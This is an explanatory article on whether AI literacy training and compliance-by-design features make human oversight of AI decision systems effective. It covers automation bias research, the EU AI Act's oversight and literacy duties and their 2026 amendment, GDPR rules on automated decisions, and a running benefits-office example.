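# Can AI literacy training and compliance by design make human oversight of AI effective?

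## What is human oversight of AI, and what are training and design supposed to add?

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Laws and company policies rely on it to limit the harm from faulty systems, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for sensitive uses. It works only if the person notices that an output is wrong and then acts. People often do neither. Two widely supported remedies are teaching people about AI and building the legal requirements into the system.

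In a benefits office, an AI system might compare a claimant's documents with tax records and recommend rejection because the recorded income is higher than the income the claimant declared. The caseworker who can approve or reject that recommendation is the overseer, the person the office has assigned to carry out human oversight of the system. The tax record may be out of date because the claimant has since lost a job. A caseworker who signs the rejection without opening the recent payslips, because the system is usually right, shows automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output more than its reliability warrants. The opposite error is under-reliance, which means rejecting or discounting correct output. For example, a colleague who distrusts the software might spend public money on a claim that it had rightly flagged.

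AI literacy is the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. A course might teach the caseworker that the system uses old tax data and does badly with irregular incomes. Compliance by design means building legal requirements into a system's functions and interface, so that following them is the default or the only option. For instance, the benefits software might prevent the caseworker from closing a rejected claim until they have typed a reason.

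If the caseworker approves whatever appears on the screen, human review has no effect on the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, argued in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that when someone accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs it.

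### Three arrangements

People can oversee an AI system without approving each of its decisions. The 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI published by the European Commission name three approaches. With a human in the loop, a person approves each decision before it takes effect, as the caseworker does. With a human on the loop, the system decides claims by itself, but a supervisor monitors it and can intervene, for example by suspending all rejections if their number jumps overnight. A human in command decides whether, when and how the office uses the system. Terms vary a little, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" for a human who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance.

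People in each position can see different errors. The caseworker can find the stale income figure in one file but cannot tell from single files that the system rejects one group of claimants more often than another. A supervisor with a dashboard can see the jump in rejections but not the payslip in an individual file. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, therefore separate real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study aggregate data over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. They add a compliance layer, whose staff enforce legal and contractual duties.

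Some faults in an AI system leave people to decide only whether to use it. If a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, adding reviewers would be the wrong response. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises that such a system should not go into production until its makers have fixed it.

### Bainbridge and the operator who no longer operates

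The difficulty is much older than current AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why a person makes a poor backup for a machine. She wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Bainbridge argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the human operator an arbitrary collection of the rest, together with the duty to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that the operator has stopped practising, so a formerly experienced operator may by then be an inexperienced one. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job requires more skill than usual and a lighter workload. Similarly, people build knowledge through use and feedback, and retrieve it easily only if they use it often. She expected people to understand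 and remember little of what they learned in a classroom without practical exercises, an objection that some AI literacy courses still have to answer.

Monitoring an automatic system is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies going back to 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Bainbridge also called the operator's job "an impossible task" on logical grounds. An organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The operator cannot follow the computation in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear by what standard the operator should accept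 or reject the system's decisions.

Bainbridge's argument may apply only partly to a benefits office. The paper reviews other research and makes an argument but reports no experiment of its own, and the operators it describes may have only minutes or seconds to respond. A caseworker reads files rather than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit on attention better fits a supervisor watching a dashboard. Bainbridge also concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, and a benefit claim can usually wait a day unless the caseworker has a caseload target to meet.

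The loss of practice does carry over to casework. Caseworkers who assessed claims by hand for ten years can use that experience when they review a recommendation, but successors who have only seen claims with a recommendation attached will not have it. Bainbridge had the same worry about her own period, when former manual operators did the monitoring and were, in her words, "riding on their skills".

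She proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which seldom need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. The EDPS checklist includes a similar but more modest measure, which is that organisations should periodically test how operators decide without the system's support.

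### What an effective overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take reducing risk to be the main purpose of oversight and derive four conditions from it, all of which an effective overseer must meet.

Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. The caseworker must be able to overturn the rejection and have the payment made. A stop button that does not work, or an override that the organisation ignores by default, is what the paper calls a pseudo-option.

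Epistemic access means having sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to.

Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. An overseer may lack it because they are exhausted, or because the work is so uneventful that any normal, healthy person's mind would wander.

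The last condition, fitting intentions, requires the overseer to want to reduce the risk, with proper regard for everyone affected. A caseworker who disliked a certain group of claimants could use a working override button to harm them.

Sterz and colleagues treat each condition as a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. They also point out that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. So an office cannot fairly blame a caseworker for a wrongful rejection that he could not recognise or could not change. Gaube and colleagues warn about this situation, in which people are held responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so, while outsiders are under the illusion that humans are in control.

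The four conditions arguably describe the overseer but leave the results of oversight open. Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness by results, as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm, and rank the ways of achieving it from least to most demanding. The least demanding is for a person to take over when the system fails, and the next is to detect its errors. The most demanding is what they call synergy, where the overseer corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, up to the point where person and system together do better than either would alone. The two accounts fit together reasonably well. An office can use the conditions to find out what is missing, but it must still look at outcomes to learn whether supplying it helped.

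### What training and design can supply

Sterz and colleagues also sort examples of helpful and harmful factors by the condition each affects. All five of their technical design features, which include intervention options and explanations of the system's output, contribute to causal power or epistemic access, but none contributes to self-control or fitting intentions. Training contributes to all four conditions.

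The case for training is weaker than it looks. The sorting rests on reasoning, and the paper says that parts of it need considerable empirical research. Training adds to causal power mostly by enabling people to use controls that somebody else has already built. The list of design features is also incomplete, as the paper acknowledges. For example, it omits simulated anomalies, which the EDPS checklist recommends for maintaining operators' attention and which act on self-control. However, Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise the rate of computer failure artificially, because operators would stop trusting the system. The table adapts the analysis to the benefits office.

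| Condition | What design can supply | What training can supply | What neither supplies alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A working override; a way to halt the system | Practice with the controls | Authority to use them without reprisal |
| Epistemic access | Source documents, explanations, confidence scores | The system's limits and past failures | Time to read the file; long experience of benefit claims |
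| Self-control | Prompts and simulated anomalies that renew attention | Noticing one's own lapses | A bearable workload and varied work |
| Fitting intentions | Very little | A clear account of what the role is for | Targets that reward correct decisions |

Two public programmes that the EDPS describes show how much the last column matters. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to override the algorithm, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override it. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Advisers in those offices had little or no causal power despite their formal authority.

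Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review. In the EDPS's reading, staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override the system, but their intentions did not fit the task. A course on automation bias would probably not have changed the targets. Neither case is a controlled comparison, though, so nobody can say what difference better training alone would have made in Poland, where training was also lacking.

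### Three kinds of design feature

Compliance by design covers features that serve different purposes. Some let people intervene, such as an override button within easy reach, a manual mode, or a control that halts the system in a safe state, like the "stop" button mentioned in Article 14 of the AI Act.

Other features enforce a procedure. The software may require a written reason, log every override for later analysis, or hold back a decision with legal effects until a second person has checked it independently.

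The remaining features are meant to improve the overseer's judgement. They include warnings and confidence scores, which estimate how likely an output is to be correct. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of guiding questions on conformity with the AI Act, mentions several more, including progressive disclosure, which presents information in steps, and a choice of alternative outputs instead of a single prediction. Cognitive forcing is also in this group. It is an interface step that makes users think before accepting advice, for instance by having them record a judgement before the system's recommendation appears.

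An inspector can verify the controls and procedures in an afternoon by pressing the button and reading the log, but neither check shows whether anyone catches errors. Suppose the benefits system handles 1,000 claims in a month and gets 50 wrong, and the log records 50 overrides. The caseworkers may have found every error, or they may have overturned 50 correct recommendations and let all 50 wrong ones through. To tell which happened, the office must know which outputs were wrong, and it can't learn that from a record of overrides. Similarly, according to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show whether the officers were alert and the tool was good, or whether they were following poor recommendations through inattention.

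Written records have a further weakness, which Bainbridge noticed in control rooms. Managers made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but operators could write down numbers without noticing what they were. Caseworkers who must fill in a reason field may likewise enter a stock phrase without thinking about the case. Sterz and colleagues also suggest that overseers who must file a report after each override may let the system's output stand if they doubt that they could justify overriding it. If approving a rejection takes one click and overturning it requires a written paragraph, the procedure pushes the caseworker towards agreement.

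Warnings, confidence scores and forced pauses are at least designed to address the error itself. An inspector can confirm that a confidence score is on the screen, but this doesn't show that it helps. The score helps if the caseworker reads it, understands it and opens the payslips when it is low, and finding out whether this happens takes an experiment with people making real or realistic decisions.

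## What does the law require of providers, deployers and overseers?

In the European Union, the AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. In the benefits example, the software company is the provider and the office is the deployer. The Act places no duties on the caseworker who oversees the system. The Act's definition of "operators" includes providers, deployers and importers but not overseers, as shown in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the opening chapter as it has stood since 27 July 2026. The caseworker's obligations come instead from their employment contract and the law that governs the office.

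Most of the oversight duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. These are systems used for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, education, migration and access to benefits and other essential services, and AI in some regulated products. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5–15% of systems on the EU market are high-risk.

### What the provider must build

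Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and may leave others to the deployer. For example, the software company might build an override button and advise the office to have a second caseworker check every rejected disability claim.

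Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and detect anomalies;
- "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
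- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for instance with a "stop" button.

Most of this list supports epistemic access and causal power, two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. Awareness of automation bias may help with self-control, but nothing on the list concerns the overseer's intentions.

On a narrow reading, the law requires only that overseers be able to do all these things. The software company could therefore comply by providing a working override button, even if no caseworker ever pressed it.

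The article prescribes a full checking procedure for only one use, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

Articles 12 and 13 cover the information that oversight depends on. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically, so that someone can later reconstruct what it did. Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions for use that describe, among other things, the system's accuracy, its known limitations and the oversight measures. The provider of the benefits software should therefore use the instructions to warn the office that the system does badly with irregular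 incomes.

### What the deployer must arrange

The central duty for deployers is in Article 26(2), which requires them to assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the provision in its current form.

Article 26 does not specify how much of each is necessary. Authority presumably means more than a formal right to override. The Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged overrides had that right but could seldom use it. Support could include enough time to read a file, but the article sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload. Article 26(3) also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The text therefore allows an office to argue that it is free to set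 daily targets, and a regulator to reply that a caseworker with two minutes per claim lacks the necessary support.

Other parts of Article 26 may prevent errors before they reach the caseworker. To the extent the office controls the input data, it must ensure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, which gives it a reason to replace outdated tax records. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell claimants that it uses the system. If the office has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

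Article 27 also requires a public body such as the benefits office to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The office must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The assessment must describe how the office will implement human oversight and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. Article 27 does not require the office to test whether its caseworkers catch errors.

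### What changed in 2026, and when the duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026 but left the wording of Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 unchanged.

It did narrow the reach of Article 14 for some products. The Commission can now limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 where product safety law already gives equal or higher protection, and it must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery law. Neither change affects the benefits office, whose software is high-risk because of what it is used for.

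The postponement does affect the office.

| Duty | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | Already applies, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as benefits and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's legislators justified the delay by saying that technical standards and guidance were late and that national authorities did not yet exist. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary of the changes by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission had proposed that the rules start once it had decided that standards and other compliance tools were ready. Parliament and the Council rejected this and set fixed dates.

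As of October 2026, no provider has had to comply with Article 14 and no deployer with Article 26. There are no inspections, fines or judgments under either article that could show whether the rules make oversight effective. Evidence has to come from experiments and from older systems governed by other laws.

If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant start date, it may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment tool first sold in early 2027 could therefore still be on sale, unchanged, in 2029. However, the Act as adopted in 2024 required systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030, whatever their age.

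The missing standards matter because Article 14 is so general. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows it, its system is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The relevant draft for human oversight is prEN 18229-1, which also covers logging and transparency. It was still under development in December 2025, and the July 2026 amendment cited the delay in standards as a reason for postponement. Until a final version exists, providers have to decide for themselves what "effectively" requires.

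### The shrinking duty to teach AI literacy

Article 4 applies to providers and deployers of AI systems at every level of risk. The 2024 version required them to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. This was already a duty to make an effort rather than to guarantee a result, but it did specify the result they had to aim for.

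In November 2025 the Commission proposed to remove the AI literacy duty from companies and other organisations. According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission and the member states would only have encouraged AI literacy. Parliament rejected this in March 2026 and proposed a duty to "support" literacy. The final text follows Parliament's wording almost exactly.

Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people. Under the new article, they need not guarantee a specific level of literacy for any individual. The European Union's legislators explained that strict obligations did not suit every type of organisation and placed an extra burden on smaller firms, but they still called literacy a strategic priority. The Commission must now publish practical examples of compliance, and the European AI Board, which brings together the member states,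 must recommend common objectives.

Regulators can still enforce the obligation to take suitable measures. An office that gave its caseworkers no instruction would be in breach. One that showed every employee the same general video about chatbots might also be in breach, because its measures must still take account of what staff already know, the context in which they use the system and the people it affects. However, an office that ran a well-designed course would probably comply even if half of the caseworkers failed the test at the end. Under the old wording, a regulator could have asked whether they had reached a sufficient level of AI literacy.

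Neither version required staff to become better at catching errors. A caseworker could have all the knowledge and awareness the Act counts as AI literacy and still miss the outdated income figure.

The penalties also differ between organisations. The Act does not itself set a maximum fine for breaching Article 4, so for most organisations the consequences depend on national law. Under the amendment, however, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, may fine the operators it supervises directly for breaching any provision that applies to them. These are mainly companies that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model, and very large online platforms and search engines. The benefits office belongs to neither group.

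The amendment kept the stricter training requirement in Article 26(2) for overseers of high-risk systems, but this requirement does not apply to the benefits office until December 2027. Until then, the weakened Article 4 is the only duty in the AI Act to teach the caseworker anything. After that date, the weakening of Article 4 will matter most for systems outside the high-risk list, such as a chatbot an employee uses to summarise letters.

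### Who can prevent automation bias?

The Act names automation bias only in Article 14, among the duties of providers. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, and they found little in the legislative history to explain why legislators chose only this one. An earlier Parliament opinion referred to experiments and called for safety by design, together with meaningful oversight based on appropriate training, to overcome the bias. The recitals of the final Act, which set out its reasons, omit this passage.

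Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, where the deployer controls many of its causes. The psychological literature they draw on links it to tiredness, conscientiousness, training, workload, task complexity, the social environment and accountability for the outcome, as well as to the interface and the information it presents. The software company can improve the screen and the manual, but it can't stop the office from giving each caseworker 80 files a day or assigning the work to someone who has just finished a night shift. They attribute the mismatch to the Act's origins in product safety law, which concentrates on whoever makes the product.

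They propose to close the gap by interpretation. If legislators thought automation bias serious enough to name in Article 14, the "necessary" competence, training and support in Article 26(2) should include whatever overseers need to remain aware of it. This reading is plausible, and it would give deployers a duty regarding the causes of automation bias that they control. But a deployer could object that Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, and no court has ruled on the question.

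A second problem is the word "aware". Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a mere notification requirement. The software company could add a sentence to the manual, or a banner to the login screen, saying that people sometimes rely too much on AI. A caseworker might read it once and then approve the next 80 recommendations without opening a payslip. The emphasis on awareness also leaves out useful measures such as giving each caseworker half as many files, which might reduce automation bias considerably without making anyone more aware of it.

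Laux and Ruschemeier reply that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so effectiveness is also the legal standard for the awareness measures. A provider that never finds out whether its warning works has not met the requirement. If automation bias occurs anyway, that could be evidence of a breach, although a single wrong decision will rarely prove that bias caused it.

Article 14's purpose supports this reading better than its wording does. Its stated aim is protection, and a warning that changes nothing does not protect claimants. But the wording requires that people "can" effectively oversee the system and that the provider "enable" them to do so. The software company could accept that oversight should be effective and still argue that it had supplied everything needed, so the office was responsible for the failure.

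Some providers may avoid Article 14 because Article 6(3) lets them conclude from their own assessment that a system for one of the listed uses is not high-risk. One permitted ground covers tools that look for patterns in assessments people have already completed, as long as the tools are not meant to replace or influence those assessments without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may follow such a tool too readily whatever its maker intended, and that no authority reviews the provider's conclusion before launch. The 2026 amendment kept the duty to document the assessment and register the system, but simplified the registration.

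### The case for asking only for awareness

Laux and Ruschemeier give several reasonable grounds for the weak wording. Research on automation bias in people who work with AI is still developing, and the causes of this bias in high-risk uses, and the remedies for it, remain uncertain. Legal scholars also disagree about whether and how law can reduce cognitive biases. It is also unclear how automation bias interacts with algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate. If the law had prescribed a particular warning or training method in 2024, every provider might have had to adopt one that later experiments showed to be useless.

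Measures against automation bias can also cause overcorrection. Suppose again that the benefits system handles 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. A prominent warning on every recommendation might help caseworkers catch 20 more of the wrong ones, but might also lead them to overturn 60 of the 950 correct ones. The office would then make 40 more mistakes. A provider that fears liability for automation bias has an incentive to express doubt about every recommendation, because overcorrection harms the deployer and the people whose cases it decides rather than the provider.

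Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may deliberately tolerate such mistakes because legislators preferred occasional human error to letting machines take over decisions unnoticed. How reasonable this is depends on what the AI is used for. If a caseworker wrongly overturns a rejection, the state loses some money, but a doctor who wrongly overrides a correct insulin dose could injure the patient.

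These are good reasons not to write one remedy into the law, but weaker reasons not to measure the results, because a provider can count missed errors and false overrides without knowing in advance which design will reduce them. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the duty changes with the evidence. They think the "gold standard" might be testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would impose the cost on all high-risk systems. A checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified would be cheaper.

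### What Spain advises providers to build

Some national regulators have published advice while the European standard is unfinished. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, has a non-binding guide to Article 14. The guide developed from a pilot scheme in which companies worked through the Act's requirements with experts and authorities. It uses two invented systems as examples, one that proposes amounts of aid for families and one that manages an insulin pump.

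AESIA's advice to providers starts with the interface, which should explain the system's behaviour in language that suits each group of users. Officials who grant aid, for example, should see whether the system follows the aid policy, how accurate its predictions have been and whether it treats similar families alike. The system should also be able to show a family why it refused their application and in what circumstances it would have accepted it.

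AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system before it takes effect, even when there are many actions. It is wary of later review because some harm to fundamental rights is hard to undo. In the aid example, the official goes through the applications one by one and sets the final amount. Whatever the level of autonomy, the provider must build a mechanism that switches the system off immediately, and the system should record both the proposed action and the one the person finally took.

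The most specific measure against automation bias is a "forced error" mode, in which the system is set to produce some wrong outputs. For instance, it might propose an amount of aid that does not fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct amount. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training to assess how well staff can monitor the system. AESIA would allow it only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real error.

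This is much better than a notice in the manual, because it shows how individual officials respond to wrong output. However, the guide sets no pass mark or minimum number of errors, and it does not require anyone to count how often officials reject correct proposals. People who know they are being tested may also be more alert than usual. And if the invented errors are much easier to spot than real ones, catching them reveals little about whether officials would catch real ones. For example, an amount that plainly contradicts the family's file is easier to spot than a tax record that looks correct but is a year out of date.

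AESIA also recommends training plans for everyone who works with the system, and tests of whether they have learned the material. This goes further than the amended Article 4, which does not require any particular level of AI literacy.

AESIA's advice on the automation bias clause is less convincing. The agency takes the clause to mean that people who use the system should know they have final responsibility for a decision. That may encourage care, but it could also leave them with responsibility without agency, which Gaube and colleagues warn about.

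### When human involvement has to be real

Even before 2027, the quality of the benefits office's human review matters legally. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent.

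An office without one of these grounds needs a human to take part in the decision. If the caseworker signs every rejection without reading it, the office may still be making unlawful automated decisions, which is the situation the EDPS described. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the requirements for human involvement remain unclear, and that it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person really made a given decision.

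The Court of Justice of the EU considered a related problem in 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculated a person's score, and a lender then decided whether to grant a loan. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment, the test was whether the lender's decision rested decisively on the score, even if the responsible employee had the formal and substantive power to decide otherwise.

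They conclude that even if a provider and a deployer fulfil Articles 14(4)(b) and 26(2) of the AI Act, and the overseer is fully aware of automation bias, the decision could still count as automated under the GDPR. If the benefits office trained its caseworkers and gave them a working override, but they let the recommendation settle nearly every claim, the office would still have a problem under Article 22 of the GDPR. As with VioGén, the rate at which caseworkers agreed with the system would not be enough to show whether the decisions were automated. The office would need some evidence that the caseworkers had weighed the payslips and other documents themselves.

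A person can also be genuinely involved in a decision without providing effective oversight. If a caseworker studies each file, thinks independently and still reaches the wrong answer, a human has made the decision. The GDPR's restriction on automated decisions would not apply, but the claimant would be no better off.

The United Kingdom has similar rules. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so a purely formal signature does not count. But the Act permits more automated decisions than EU law does, provided that people can obtain human intervention and contest the result.

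Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to federal government departments, sorts systems into four levels of impact. In its 2019 version, a human had to make the final decision at the two highest levels. At the highest level, staff also had to take recurring training, and the department needed a way to verify that they had completed it. An attendance register would satisfy that requirement, even though it wouldn't show whether staff could recognise a wrong recommendation.

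## Why do people accept wrong output from a machine, and how often?

Under the AI Act, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, but the Act does not explain its causes. Psychologists studied the bias first in aviation and later in health care. Their main explanation is that people have limited attention and give less of it to a machine that is usually right. How often people accept wrong output varies between experiments. In some, participants followed most of the bad advice they received, while in others they ignored good advice.

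### How a reliable system leads to missed errors

Suppose, as before, that the benefits system handles 1,000 claims in a month and gets 50 wrong. A new caseworker checks the payslips behind every recommendation, spending ten minutes on each claim. The payslips confirm the recommendation in 19 files out of 20, so she spends 200 minutes checking for each error she finds, while phone calls and new claims pile up. After a few weeks she opens the payslips only when something looks odd. She gets no sign that she is checking too little, because the system is still usually right and a wrongly rejected claimant may appeal months later to another department, or not appeal at all.

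She has even less reason to check a more accurate system. If the provider cuts the number of wrong outputs from 50 to 10, she will spend 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours, checking for each error she finds.

Checking a machine's output less can be sensible, and few people redo a calculator's sums by hand. It becomes automation bias if, for example, a caseworker stops opening the payslips of claimants with irregular incomes, even though the system does badly with those claims.

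*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that describes this substitution: the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error means following an automated recommendation that is wrong, as when the caseworker signs a rejection based on an old tax record. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the software approves a claim without identifying that the claimant also qualifies for a disability supplement, and the caseworker misses it too.

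Researchers had usually treated automation bias separately from complacency, the tendency to monitor an automatic process too little. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated process for attention, while automation bias appears when people use imperfect decision aids. Both depend on the person, the situation and the system together, so the same caseworker might check carefully on a quiet day and hardly at all before a deadline.

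Some experiments have measured where people look. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which the AI marked scans with cancer as clear. The readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, as expected under the attention account.

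However, some people have the contrary evidence in front of them and still follow the machine. A caseworker may open a payslip, see that the income is lower than the tax record shows, and assume that the system has accounted for something she doesn't know about. Making her open the payslip would not prevent that error, because she would also need a reason to believe the payslip over the system.

### Why experts make these errors too

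Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. The likely reason is that expertise gives people more knowledge without making them more attentive. An expert can't apply her knowledge to a case file she doesn't open, and after seeing the system get thousands of cases right, she may feel justified in not opening it.

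Their conclusion about training is a serious objection to relying on AI literacy, but it covers research published by 2010, long before current AI systems or courses about them. They also found that automation bias affects teams, so an office that adds a second reviewer should not assume that the two will make independent mistakes, especially if both see the same recommendation before they open the file.

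Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how much experience helps. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers made the suggestion right in all of the first ten cases and wrong in 12 of the next 40.

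| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the least experienced, but still got more than half wrong. The least experienced were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

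The right-hand column is close to a hit rate, the share of wrong outputs that an overseer catches. The true hit rate may be higher, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong rating. The middle column shows that each group also overturned roughly one correct suggestion in five, since a radiologist who gave an incorrect rating when the suggestion was correct must have rejected it. The same people relied on the system too much in some cases and too little in others. Telling them to be more sceptical might have raised both the hit rate and the share of correct suggestions they overturned.

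These percentages do not predict what would happen in a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the researchers simulated the system, so the study measured the response to supposed AI advice rather than to a tool in use. With only 27 readers, each experience group was small. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have built trust faster than a real product would. But 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, which gave the radiologists many more chances to become suspicious than a better system would. The study also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so the fall from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice.

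### What the 26% figure means

To isolate the harm of wrong advice, researchers have to compare people who receive it with people who receive no advice. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) made this comparison in *Automation bias*, a systematic review of 74 papers from several fields. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, a legal paper that summarises the evidence, reports that they judged the bias to be "a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields". Their best-known result is that wrong advice from a decision support system raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

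Goddard and colleagues calculated the 26% figure from only four of the 74 papers, all from health care, in which some people made decisions with the system and others without it. It means that people given wrong advice made 26% more errors than they would have made anyway, not that they accepted wrong advice 26% of the time. If clinicians working alone would get 20 of 100 difficult cases wrong, wrong advice would raise this to about 25. If they would get only two of 100 easier cases wrong, it would rise to about two and a half. The number of extra errors therefore depends on how hard the cases are.

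Goddard and colleagues report that most research found clinicians performed better overall with decision support, and the figure does not show that it does more harm than good. For example, clinicians working alone might make 20 mistakes in 100 cases. With a system that gives right advice in 90 cases and wrong advice in ten, their error rate might fall to 10% when the advice is right and rise to 25% when it is wrong. They would then make nine mistakes in the first group and two or three in the second, or about 12 in total. Patients as a whole would be better off, but the ten whose cases the system got wrong would be worse off than without it, and human oversight exists mainly for people in their position.

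Single experiments have found much larger effects than the pooled figure. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 participants simulated prescribing tasks with correct, incorrect or no alerts. Participants made commission errors in 52% to 66% of cases, depending on the conditions, and incorrect decision support increased omission errors by 25% to 33%. People with decision support also spent less of their time looking at drug references, and those who looked less made more errors.

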